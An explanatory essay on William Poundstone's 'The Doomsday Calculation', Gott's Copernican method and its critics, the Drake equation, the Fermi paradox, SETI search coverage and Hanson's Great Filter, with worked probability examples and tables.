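# William Poundstone on the Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and SETI

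## How does Poundstone predict how long humanity will last?

*The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), by the journalist William Poundstone, is a popular science book about whether probability theory can predict how long the human race will survive. It was published in Britain as *How to Predict Everything*. According to a review by the bookseller NHBS, the first of the book's two halves introduces the doomsday argument, the claim that our place in the order of human births is evidence about how many humans will ever live. Poundstone then applies the same kind of reasoning to other subjects. RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* (2019) mentions finance, quantum physics, the threat from artificial intelligence and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Kirkus Reviews' *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019) quotes a passage in which Poundstone adds the question of why we see no evidence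 of extraterrestrials.

That puzzle is the Fermi question, or Fermi paradox. The galaxy is old and large enough for many civilizations to have spread through it, so why do we see none? If civilizations tend not to last long, that would be at least part of an answer, so a rule for predicting their lifespans is relevant to the paradox.

### The Copernican method

The rule Poundstone relies on comes from J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist. In 1969, while travelling around Europe just after graduating from Harvard, Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He assumed only that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. His approach is called the "Copernican method" because Copernicus had similarly denied that the Earth has a special place in space. Gott published it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future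 prospects* (1993).

If you come across something at a random point in its total lifetime T, when its age is t, the fraction t/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 50 percent chance that it falls between 1/4 and 3/4. The time remaining is three times the time elapsed at 1/4, and a third of it at 3/4. So you can predict with 50 percent confidence that the thing will last for another 1/3 to 3 times its current age. For the Wall, that meant another 2 2/3 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later, in 1989.

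The same method works for other confidence levels. The future is at least Y times as long as the past exactly when t/T is no more than 1/(1 + Y), and the chance of that is 1/(1 + Y). For Y = 39, the chance is 1/40, or 2.5 percent. For Y = 1/39, it is 39/40, or 97.5 percent. Gott prefers the 95 percent range between these two, from 1/39 to 39 times the past. Under that range, the Wall had between eleven weeks and 312 years left, which is so wide that a correct prediction is much less impressive.

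Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applies the 95 percent version to our species. Homo sapiens is about 200,000 years old, so it should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott compares this with the fossil record, in which mammal species last two million years on average. An estimate based on that average alone would give us between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. He finds the similarity "sobering" because the first estimate doesn't use the fact that we are mammals.

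He does not use the rule everywhere. Wedding guests, for example, cannot use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they are there to see it begin.

### Why 760 years?

Gott's range for the species counts calendar years. Poundstone counts people, and his future is far shorter.

In *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an essay for the news site Vox, Poundstone (2019) estimates how long humanity will last from the number of people born so far. Demographers put that number at about 100 billion. If I am a random entry in the complete list of humans, past and future, there is an even chance that I am in the second half and so fewer than 100 billion births remain. About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, the next 100 billion births would take roughly 770 years, which Poundstone gives as "about 760". So humanity has a 50 percent chance of going extinct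 within that time, and otherwise could last much longer.

Poundstone counts births rather than years because the population has exploded in the past few millennia, as he explains in a passage of the essay quoted in BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct In The Next 760 Years*. For most of our species' 200,000 years, the human population was small. A person picked at random from all humans is much more likely to come from a crowded century than from a sparsely populated one, so Gott's assumption that every moment of the lifetime is equally likely is wrong if the moments are years. It has a better chance of being right if they are births.

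The gap is this large because the birth rate has risen. A hundred billion births over 200,000 years is an average of 500,000 a year. Today's rate is 260 times higher, so the next hundred billion births would take 1/260 as long.

| | Counting years | Counting births, at 130 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of ending within | 200,000 years | 770 years |
| 50 percent range | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 260 to 2,300 years |
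| 95 percent range | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 20 to 30,000 years |

The two columns contradict each other. Counting by years gives humanity an 87 percent chance of lasting another 30,000 years, while counting by births, at a steady birth rate, gives a 2.5 percent chance. Gott has published both kinds of estimate. BroBible reports that he gave a range of 12 to 18,000 years in 1993, but his 2007 paper still includes the figure of 7.8 million years. Someone who accepts the reasoning about crowded centuries should reject the left-hand column, which is based on years.

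The 760-year estimate also depends on its inputs. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, which puts the even-odds point at nearly 890 years. The future birth rate matters much more, because the method limits the number of births still to come and only indirectly the date, a point Poundstone credits to the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen. If births fell to a tenth of today's number, the next 100 billion would take about 7,700 years. Poundstone finds it hard to see this as good news, since a sharp fall might mean a catastrophe with a handful of survivors. It might also mean something pleasant, such as longer lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) observes in *The Doomsday Argument* that if people lived much longer, the same number of births would be compatible with humanity surviving for millions of years.

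### Who belongs on the list?

Self-sampling means reasoning as if one were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. In Poundstone's list, the class is all humans, though it is not obvious why. Scientific American raises the questions of whether Neanderthals belong on the list and whether our descendants would stay on it if they turned into cyborgs. If they would not, the list could end while they were still alive and well, which makes the 760 years harder to read as a forecast of death.

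Mark Greenberg raises a more basic objection in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books. He argues that the doomsday argument's fundamental mistake is to treat us as typical humans and therefore as random samples of the species. No one drew us from an urn, but defenders of self-sampling can answer that "random" describes our ignorance, just as a card already dealt face down is still random to the player. That answer works only to the extent that we don't know when we live, and we know a good deal about that.

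Gott's 95 percent rule has to fail for the very first and very last people on the list, who make up the other 5 percent. An early human who used it would have badly underestimated our future. This is a popular objection to the rule, but it is weaker than it looks, because the early human's error is part of that 5 percent. The objection does show that those people can't tell from the rule that they are the exceptions.

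### Carter and Leslie start somewhere else

The physicist Brandon Carter came up with a doomsday argument before Gott but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Their version also uses self-sampling, but it begins with prior probabilities, which are how likely one thinks each possible future is before taking one's own birth rank into account. These are based on ordinary evidence, such as the risk of nuclear war. The argument then uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to adjust them for birth rank.

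Bostrom works an example with two possible futures, one in which 200 billion humans will ever live and one in which 200 trillion will. Based on the ordinary evidence, an optimist might give the small total a probability of 5 percent and the large one 95 percent. But the optimist's birth rank is about 60 billion, Bostrom's figure for the number of past births. If the optimist is a random human, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion under the small total and 1 in 200 trillion under the large one, so the rank is 1,000 times as likely under the small total. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood changes the odds from 5 against 95 to 5,000 against 95, which raises the probability of the small total from 5 percent to about 98 percent.

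The argument does not predict a single date. A person who initially gave the small total one chance in a million would end up giving it about one in a thousand, and would still have little reason to worry. Leslie himself stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities and that we can still improve our prospects by reducing the dangers. Gott's version does not take the dangers into account. Bostrom thinks that disqualifies it, because a member of a gang about to blow up Stonehenge should not predict its future from its age. He considers Leslie's version a great improvement, though he believes that it fails too.

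### Caves and the dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar objection to Gott's argument for years, using more mathematics. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that about half of any large, fairly chosen group of living dogs are in the first half of their lives. But it does not follow that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching twenty-four. Once you know the dog's age, the relevant comparison is with other dogs that reached twelve, and their prospects depend on how long dogs live.

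Let S(t) be the probability that a thing of this kind lasts at least to age t. Given that it has reached t, the chance that it reaches (1 + Y) times t is S((1 + Y)t) divided by S(t). For this to equal Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age, S(t) must be proportional to 1/t. Half of the things that reach any given age must then survive to twice that age, so they have no characteristic lifespan. Caves accepts that Gott's rule is your "best bet" when you can identify no time scale. Where there is a time scale, the rule gives absurd results, such as a 2.5 percent chance that a one-month-old baby will die before tomorrow and an even chance that a 60-year-old will live to 120.

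In 1999 Caves offered to bet against Gott's rule. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. For each, he offered Gott a 1,000-dollar bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to double its age. By his own rule, Gott could expect to make 3,000 dollars, but he declined, saying he doesn't bet. All six dogs were dead by June 2008, so Gott would have lost 6,000 dollars.

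Gott replied that Caves had picked dogs that were special by definition. The rule should work for a random dog, or for all 24 together, and he expected the 95 percent version to be right for at least 22 of them. He could also point out that, of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper came out, the 95 percent range had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. In his view, better data can narrow the range without refuting it, just as a sharper telescope can place a star within a smaller box. Under the rule, Bill Clinton had between 3 and 4,953 days left in office. The record of earlier presidents and the constitutional limit on terms narrowed that to between 226 and 2,796 days, and he left after 2,795.

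This is a fair defence of the wide ranges, but it does not help much with the bet. The world leaders are a whole group chosen without regard to how long each had served, and Caves agrees that the rule works for such groups. For a twelve-year-old dog, the 95 percent range runs from four months to 468 more years, and the dog will very probably die within it. But the even-odds point of twelve more years, the same kind of figure as Poundstone's 760 years, is still badly wrong.

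So a good deal depends on whether humanity is like the dogs. Gott says it isn't, because we have no records of how long other intelligent species last. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, a New York Times essay on the dispute (Glanz, 2000), quotes him as saying that with so little prior information, the formula is "maybe the best estimate you have". He borrows an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland. An astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, knowing nothing about them except that a clock beside each one shows how long it has been erupting. Surely the astronaut should expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago.

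That seems right for the geysers, but we know more about ourselves than the astronaut does about them. If we were a typical mammal species, lasting two million years on average, the chance of our extinction in the next 760 years would be about 0.04 percent. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases raise that chance, though informed people disagree about how much. Either way, we have prior information and should start from it, as Leslie does. Someone whose only relevant information was their birth rank and the current birth rate would give even odds of extinction within 760 years.

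### Where Poundstone stands

In a question-and-answer post about *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone says that he, like almost everyone, first thought the argument "completely nuts" and took it for a classic paradox with a hidden error. He now believes that there is no "error" in Gott's version and that, "given its modest assumptions", its predictions are valid statements of probability. He is right about the derivation, but this doesn't answer Caves, who objects to one of the assumptions, which is not modest when the argument is applied to a dog or a baby.

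Poundstone also argues that the result is less shocking than it sounds. He writes that anyone who thinks seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may feel that even odds on another 760 years is "pretty good". This argument draws on evidence about actual dangers, which Gott's rule leaves out. But on Leslie's view, a reader who already gave humanity even odds because of those dangers would have to become more pessimistic after considering birth rank. Bostrom rejects that further shift, and *The Doomsday Calculation* reports that he puts the probability of long-term survival at about three in four.

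## How many civilizations should we expect to hear from?

Poundstone counts the Fermi paradox among "perhaps the most significant applications" of doomsday reasoning. The paradox is older than that reasoning and began over lunch in the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

### From Fermi's lunch to Drake's equation

Three of the four people at the lunch table later described the conversation in letters, which Jones collected in *Where Is Everybody?*, a Los Alamos report of 1985. On the way to lunch, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his companions talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that blamed aliens for the city's missing trash cans. Later, during a conversation about something else, Fermi asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

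One of them, Herbert York, remembered that Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, of life and of humans, and how long high technology was likely to last. Fermi concluded that aliens ought to have visited us long ago and many times. York remembered less clearly how Fermi explained their absence, but one explanation was that technological civilizations don't last long enough. Fermi never published anything on the subject, according to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*. It was Michael Hart who argued in 1975 that a spacefaring civilization would fill the galaxy within a few million years, so the absence of settlers means there are no extraterrestrials.

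The astronomer Frank Drake arrived at a similar chain of estimates in 1961. He had carried out the first search for alien radio signals the year before, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked him to convene a meeting on the chances of success. As Drake recalls in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, he needed a subject for each session. He realized that if he multiplied the subjects together, he would get N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

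N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The table gives the values Drake preferred fifty years later. It also gives the ranges that *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses to represent what scientists know.

| Factor | Meaning | Drake | Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed per year | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1 |
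| ne | Habitable planets in each such system | 3 | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets where life begins | 1 | Almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those that become detectable | 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Average years for which they stay detectable | 10,000 | 100 to 10 billion |

Astronomers have since measured the first two factors fairly well. They know the rate of star formation to within a factor of about ten, and they have found that most stars have planets. They have also made progress on the third. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) notes that data from the Kepler space telescope suggest the galaxy has billions of Earth-size planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water.

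The other four factors are still guesses. Drake sets fl at 1 partly because life appeared on Earth about as early as it could have. That evidence is weaker than it looks. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have observers, so we would see an early start on Earth even if life almost never begins. Sandberg and colleagues credit this point to Brandon Carter, who also devised the first doomsday argument, and William McCrea.

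### When N equals L

Suppose the first six factors multiply to 1, so that one new civilization becomes detectable each year. If each stays detectable for L years, the ones detectable today are the L civilizations that appeared within the last L years. An average of 70 years means 70 civilizations, and 10,000 years means 10,000. Distance doesn't change the count, because a signal sent for L years takes L years to pass the Earth, however late it arrives. Drake often sets N equal to L in this way, although the values in his column multiply to 24 a year, which would make N 240,000 if L is 10,000.

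Under the shortcut, the estimate depends entirely on L. In the NHBS review of Poundstone's book, Leon (2020) observes that asking how long extraterrestrial civilizations survive is "the doomsday argument by another name". We know the age of only one civilization, our own. If we assume it is typical, a rule that predicts our future from our past also gives us some information about how long others survive.

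The two questions are not quite the same, because L measures how long a civilization is detectable, and a civilization may go quiet without dying. Drake points out that Earth is already getting quieter, since cable and satellite television leak much less into space than the old transmitters did. He thinks a civilization might emit accidental signals for only hundreds of years.

Michael Shermer, who interviewed Poundstone about the book in Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with William Poundstone* (2019), has instead estimated L from history. His *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?* averages the lifespans of 60 human civilizations, from the ancient world to modern states, and gets about 420 years. This average is a poor guide to L because an alien astronomer would look for signs of technology from the whole planet, and technology on Earth did not end when one Chinese dynasty gave way to the next.

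Gott's rule can also be used to estimate how long radio searching will last, though this illustrative calculation comes from neither Gott nor Poundstone. Radio searching began in 1960, so in 2026 it is 66 years old. The rule gives a 95 percent chance that it will continue for between 66/39 and 66 × 39 more years, or 1.7 to 2,574 years, and an even chance that its total lifespan will be under 132 years.

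But L is an average, so to calculate it we have to assume that the lifespans of civilizations in general follow the same distribution. Under Gott's rule, the chance that a total lifespan exceeds t years is 66/t, for any t above 66. A lifespan between 1,000 and 10,000 years is a tenth as likely as one between 100 and 1,000, but ten times as long on average, so each range adds about 152 years to the overall average. Each further tenfold range adds another 152 years, so with no upper limit the average is infinite.

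Sandberg and colleagues cut L off at 10 billion years because the galaxy isn't old enough for longer lifespans to make a difference. With that limit, the average lifespan is 66 times the natural logarithm of (10 billion/66), or about 1,240 years. So at one new civilization a year, we should expect about 1,240 to be transmitting at any moment. Only one civilization in 15,000 would last more than a million years, but these would make up about half of those transmitting at any moment. The answer therefore depends heavily on the rare long-lived civilizations, and we can't learn much about them from 66 years of our own history.

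Drake ran into the same difficulty. In his example, if 99 percent of civilizations are detectable for 70 years and 1 percent broadcast for a billion years out of altruism, L is 10 million years. He finds it "intuitively offensive" that one outlier should dominate, and says that a geometric mean, which gives outliers less weight, leads to his usual figure of 10,000 years. But the geometric mean in his example is only about 80 years, and the equation needs the ordinary average anyway, because if a few civilizations do transmit for a billion years, they will make up most of the civilizations we could hear.

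### Gott's aliens stay at home

Gott's own answer to Fermi does not use L. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* assumes that you are a random intelligent observer. From this, it concludes that we are unlikely to colonize the galaxy and that our population is probably above the median for intelligent species.

*A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), a later article, gives the clearest version of the reasoning about colonization. Gott puts our chance of colonizing the galaxy at about one in a billion, because doing so would multiply our population by roughly a billion and place you among the first billionth of all humans. He applies the same reasoning to aliens. If one species in a million colonized its galaxy and grew to a billion times the size of a species that stayed at home, colonists would outnumber everyone else by a thousand to one, and a random observer would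 almost certainly be a colonist. You are not one, so Gott infers that few civilizations ever colonize their galaxies. He concludes that a significant fraction of all observers must still be "sitting on their home planets", which is why they haven't come here.

Gott therefore expects to find no Dyson sphere in our galaxy and no Kardashev type III civilization within the observable horizon. A Dyson sphere is a structure, or swarm of structures, that captures most of a star's light, and a type III civilization uses the energy of an entire galaxy. *Already, Now, We Are Forgotten on Those Stellar Shores* (Corliss, 1993) quotes the passage from Gott's 1993 paper.

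In *Why Don't We See Signs of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Poundstone also points out that we listen for radio signals but don't broadcast powerfully enough to reach across interstellar distances. If most aliens are like us, they are also "lurking", or listening without sending, and a galaxy with many civilizations could still be silent. He adds that the older ones may have "advanced themselves all the way to extinction".

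Lurking explains the silence only if almost every civilization does it, because Drake's 1 percent of altruistic civilizations would be enough to fill the sky with signals. Gott's argument makes large populations improbable, because if they existed, you would probably belong to one. But it does not rule out the altruists, since an automatic beacon can run for a billion years with hardly anyone around it.

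Gott has also defended the idea with a historical example. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) reports his remark that China gave up exploration after great early success. A reader of the site replied that a planet has many cultures over its history and only one of them needs to expand. That answers the example well but doesn't affect the statistical argument, which depends on the assumption that we may count ourselves as random members of a class that includes every future colonist.

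### How big is a typical alien?

Gott's claim about population rests on the same assumption. There are more than 200 countries, but half of humanity lives in six of them, so someone who didn't know their nationality should guess a populous country. Similarly, if intelligent species vary in population as countries do, a random observer probably belongs to an unusually populous species.

The astrophysicist Fergus Simpson has taken this reasoning much further. Ruhmkorff and Jiang (2019) set out his steps in *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*. On Earth, larger animals live longer and in sparser populations, so a species of larger animals will have fewer individuals over any given period. If humans are unusually numerous, we are probably also unusually small. Assuming a certain variation in body size, Simpson calculates that a typical intelligent alien weighs about 314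 kilograms, as much as a large male grizzly bear. Smaller planets also hold fewer people, and he estimates that the typical inhabited planet has 15 million inhabitants and a radius of about 5,000 kilometres, compared with Earth's 6,371.

Ruhmkorff and Jiang accept the direction of both conclusions but reject the numbers. Simpson's assumption of one civilization per planet leaves out civilizations that span several worlds, which biases his result towards small populations. A species also doesn't need bear-sized bodies to have a small population. Around 12,000 years ago, humans had bodies much like ours but numbered between 1 and 15 million because they had no large-scale agriculture.

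Their most damaging objection is that Simpson relies on a link between body size and population density that humans fitted before farming but no longer do. If you estimated our weight from today's population density, you would get about 170 grams. Yet Simpson uses our modern numbers to work out how many aliens there should be, and then uses that link to work out how much they weigh. His figure of 314 kilograms also depends on an upper limit for the variation in body size that has little evidence behind it. So the inference gives some reason to expect aliens larger than ourselves, but almost none to expect them to be the size of bears.

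### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

All of this assumes that aliens exist. Sandberg and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that people have been too confident of that because they put a single best guess into each factor of the Drake equation.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with multiplying best guesses using a toy example. Suppose the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which gives a product of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because some draws include several very small factors that make the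 product tiny.

The Oxford group then did the same with the real equation, drawing each factor at random from estimates in the scientific literature. The mean number of civilizations was 53 million, but the median was 100, and in 30 percent of cases the expected number was below one. Poundstone compares this with guessing the wealth of the next person you pass in Manhattan. A few billionaires raise the mean far above the median, and there is still a fair chance the person is broke.

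Published guesses may share the same optimism, so Sandberg and colleagues also chose their own ranges, shown in the table. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest. The probability that life starts on a given planet depends on how much suitable chemistry there is, how much time it has, and how often a given volume of it produces something that can evolve. No one knows that rate even roughly, because the odds of assembling a molecule by chance fall exponentially with its size. These ranges give a median of 0.32 civilizations, a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

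The second pair of figures depends heavily on the range chosen for the origin of life. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* sets the median rate at one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This implies a probability of about 40 percent that life arises on fewer than one planet in ten trillion. A biologist who thought life's chemistry was better understood would choose a narrower range and get a more crowded galaxy. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) rightly notes that one can debate the values forever but can hardly object to using distributions. Drake's single value of 1 for the origin of life is a much bolder choice than this wide distribution.

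L matters less here than the N = L shortcut suggests. The shortcut holds only if new civilizations appear about once a year, and they may appear far less often. By a rough calculation, replacing the Oxford range for L with the 1,240 years from Gott's rule would raise the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 percent to about 65 percent.

### How much have radio searches covered?

According to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025), whether the silence is significant depends on how likely we would be to have noticed a civilization by now, if any exist. Drake's figure of 10,000 civilizations among 100 billion stars means one star in 10 million has a civilization, so a search of 1,000 stars has only a one in 10,000 chance of including such a star. Drake adds that a civilization might aim its beam at one star after another and reach each only once a year or so, in which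 case astronomers would have to look at every star repeatedly.

Searchers also have to choose a frequency, and they have mostly looked for radio signals confined to a very narrow band, because no known natural source produces them. According to *SETI@home* (2025), receivers that once covered thousands of hertz at a time now cover billions, in channels about one hertz wide. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) objects that preferring narrow bands assumes aliens are short of power, and that narrow-band searches struggle to cover much of the spectrum.

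Astronomers call the full range of possible signals the "cosmic haystack". Its dimensions include direction, frequency and timing, and each one multiplies the volume to search. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) estimates that a planned survey with the Allen Telescope Array in California will cover between 5 × 10^-21 and 3 × 10^-20 of the haystack, about as much as other large modern searches. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, the survey would cover between 7 and 41 litres. This comparison makes the searches look a little worse than they are, because much of the haystack consists of faint or rare signals, and a powerful, constant beacon would be far easier to find.

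Sandberg and colleagues start with a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and calculate how much each failure to find anyone should raise it. Searching 1,000 stars and finding nothing raises it to 53 percent. Knowing there is no one within 59 light years, roughly the distance at which our own ordinary emissions would be detectable, raises it to 57 percent. Knowing no one has settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6 percent. That last figure depends on civilizations tending to spread once they can, which Gott denies. If nearly all of them stay at home, the absence of visitors is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

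## What does the silence say about our chances?

Gott expects most civilizations to stay at home, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects at least a few to leave, so he finds an empty sky much harder to explain. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that a few members of a species are enough to do this, even if the rest are content where they are. Hanson also discusses imperial China, Gott's example, but draws the opposite lesson because Europeans filled the gap it left.

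Hanson gives our descendants more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching an "explosive" point within a million years. After that they would spread at close to the speed of light, taking apart asteroids and perhaps whole stars for material and energy. No one seems to have done this before us. Jupiter and the asteroid belt are still there, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see without invoking life.

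### The Great Filter

Hanson lists nine steps on the way from dead matter to a civilization we could hardly miss:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. An explosion of colonization

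There are about 10^22 stars in the observable universe, and as far as we can tell none of them has produced a civilization that got to step 9. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable. Hanson calls whatever makes it so improbable the Great Filter. Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through the earlier steps without much luck, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how we will get through the last one, but at least one of these accounts must be wrong.

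Suppose one star in a trillion reaches step 8. That would make ten billion civilizations like ours, and if none of them has expanded, the chance of getting from step 8 to step 9 is probably no more than about one in ten billion. But if only one star in 10^22 reaches step 8, we are probably alone, and the silence can't teach us anything about step 9. So the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are. The filter is called early if it consists mostly of steps we have already passed, and late if most of them are still ahead.

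Hanson keeps this worry separate from Gott's and Leslie's. It assumes only that some civilization would have expanded visibly if it could, not that we are random members of any group.

In a Goodreads review, Ivan Izo reports that the second half of Poundstone's *The Doomsday Calculation* covers the Fermi paradox and a possible great filter much more than obvious threats such as a runaway greenhouse effect. In his own summary, Izo asks whether some step in the technology needed to reach the stars inevitably causes extinction, which would be a late filter.

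### How much should the silence worry us?

A toy example, which comes from neither Hanson nor Poundstone, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that either 0 or 1,000 other civilizations have reached our stage and are close enough that we would notice if they expanded. Suppose also that every civilization, including ours, has the same probability of going on to expand visibly, either 0.5 or 0.001. If all four combinations start out equally likely, our chance of expanding is about 25 percent.

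We look at the sky and see no sign of others. If there are none, that was certain. If there are 1,000 and each had an even chance of success, the probability that all failed is 0.5^1000, or almost zero. If each had one chance in a thousand, it is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. Bayes's theorem then gives the last two columns.

| Other civilizations | Chance that each expands | Chance of silence | Probability after silence | The same, if "none" started at 10% |
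|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 19% |
| None | 0.001 | 100% | 42% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 37% | 16% | 62% |
| **Our own chance of expanding** | | | **21%** | **9.5%** |

The silence lowers our chance only from 25 to 21 percent, because our being alone would fully explain it. The drop would be much larger if we already had reason to think we are not alone. Suppose some discovery had first cut the probability of "none" from 1/2 to 1/10. The discovery alone would have left our chance at 25 percent, but the silence would then have lowered it to under 10 percent.

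Sandberg and colleagues allow a much wider range of probabilities for the origin of life, so they find that the silence mainly strengthens the case for rare life and an early filter.

### Expansion is not survival

The other 79 percent in the example is not a probability of extinction. Hanson mentions that interstellar travel may be effectively impossible, in which case we would have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any speed.

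*The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), a review by two astrophysicists and an astrobiologist, also says that a late filter need not mean extinction any time soon. If our energy use kept growing by 2.6 percent a year, the waste heat would begin to warm the planet directly by 2250. But solar panels on a tenth of the land could supply more than enough energy for a stable population to live well on 75 gigajoules per person a year. Such a civilization could last a very long time without being noticed by anyone near another star.

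Like lurking, though, this explains the silence only if nearly every civilization settles down permanently. Bostrom (2008) points out in *Where Are They?* that a civilization might change its mind after fifty thousand years, and that a single exception could fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes. A physical barrier to interstellar travel would explain the silence better than restraint, because it would stop every civilization.

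Bostrom thinks that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for the Great Filter because some civilizations would get lucky, and that a collapse lasting a thousand years is too short to matter. A civilization on an older planet could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. If the filter is still ahead of us, he thinks it is most likely a technology that almost every civilization discovers and that destroys nearly all of them.

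Even if humans went extinct, Earth might still produce a civilization that others could detect. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that it is very hard to kill all life on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years. If, as the post suggests, none of the really improbable steps happened in the last half billion years, other animals would have plenty of time to repeat what we did.

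### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

Bostrom writes that finding only "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars would lift his spirit. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could not then be the filter, so the filter would more likely be a later step, possibly one still ahead of us. Finding microbes would therefore be bad news, and finding a fossil of something like a vertebrate would be "a crushing blow", because it would rule out nearly all the early steps.

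We can't infer how often life succeeds from life on Earth, because every observer lives on a planet where it succeeded. A second, independent case would give us evidence, because we could have existed without it.

The life would have to have arisen independently, however. Hanson points out that if it started on one planet and a rock carried it to the other, we would know little more than before. Even an independent origin would leave complex cells, sex and intelligence as possible early filters, so microbes should worry us much less than the vertebrate would.

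In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found a "potential biosignature", a possible sign of ancient microbes, in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. The rock has spots containing iron minerals that microbes often help to produce on Earth, though chemistry without life can make them too. The rover drilled a sample, which is still on Mars, and scientists will probably need to study it in laboratories on Earth to decide whether microbes were involved. Even if they found life, they would still have to show that it was unrelated to life on Earth.

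### Was it hard to get this far?

In 1983, Brandon Carter argued for what amounts to an early filter. Evolution took billions of years to produce us, roughly as long as the Sun can keep the Earth habitable. The two timescales have no obvious connection, so the match would be an odd coincidence if intelligence usually evolved quickly. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, we should expect the match, because most planets would run out of time and the rare successes would tend to come late.

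Hanson considers a case in which evolution must get through n hard steps by trial and error, and step i has a small, constant chance f_i of succeeding per unit of time. The probability density for a particular set of durations is then approximately f_1 × f_2 × … × f_n, whatever the durations are, as long as they all fit into the available time T. Harder steps make the whole sequence less likely to succeed, but they have almost no effect on its timing when it does. When the sequence succeeds, the steps divide T on average into n + 1 equal stretches, the last of which is the time left over.

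In his example, a burglar has one hour to pick five locks, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five, the two easiest locks take about their usual time. The 1-hour lock takes 0.20 hours on average, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks both take 0.24, and 0.24 hours are left over.

Hanson sees a similar pattern in the fossil record and estimates seven to nine hard steps, about 0.3 billion years apart. If nine steps would normally take 30 billion years each, the Earth had roughly a 1 percent chance of passing each one in time. He adds a 1 percent chance of the right planet and a 1 percent chance that a civilization like ours neither destroys itself nor permanently bans colonization. Multiplying these eleven factors of 1/100 gives 10^-22, which is about enough to explain why no one else is visible among 10^22 stars. Most of this filter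 is behind us, but it still gives us only a 1 percent chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban, although Hanson chose equal factors for illustration.

The evidence from timing is weaker than the mathematics. Under the model with steps 0.3 billion years apart, the Earth should stay habitable for about another 0.3 billion years, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, estimates about a billion. By a rough calculation, having one billion years left out of five fits four hard steps best, but it is only about twice as likely with four as with one.

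A gap in the record may also have a cause other than bad luck. Hanson noted that complex cells appear in the fossils at about the time oxygen built up in the air, which could happen only after the iron in the oceans had rusted. Daniel Mills and colleagues developed this objection in a 2025 reassessment of the hard-steps model in *Science Advances*, suggesting that there may have been no hard steps. Changes in the environment could have determined when each step happened, and a step might look unique only because the first lineage to take it crowded out later ones.

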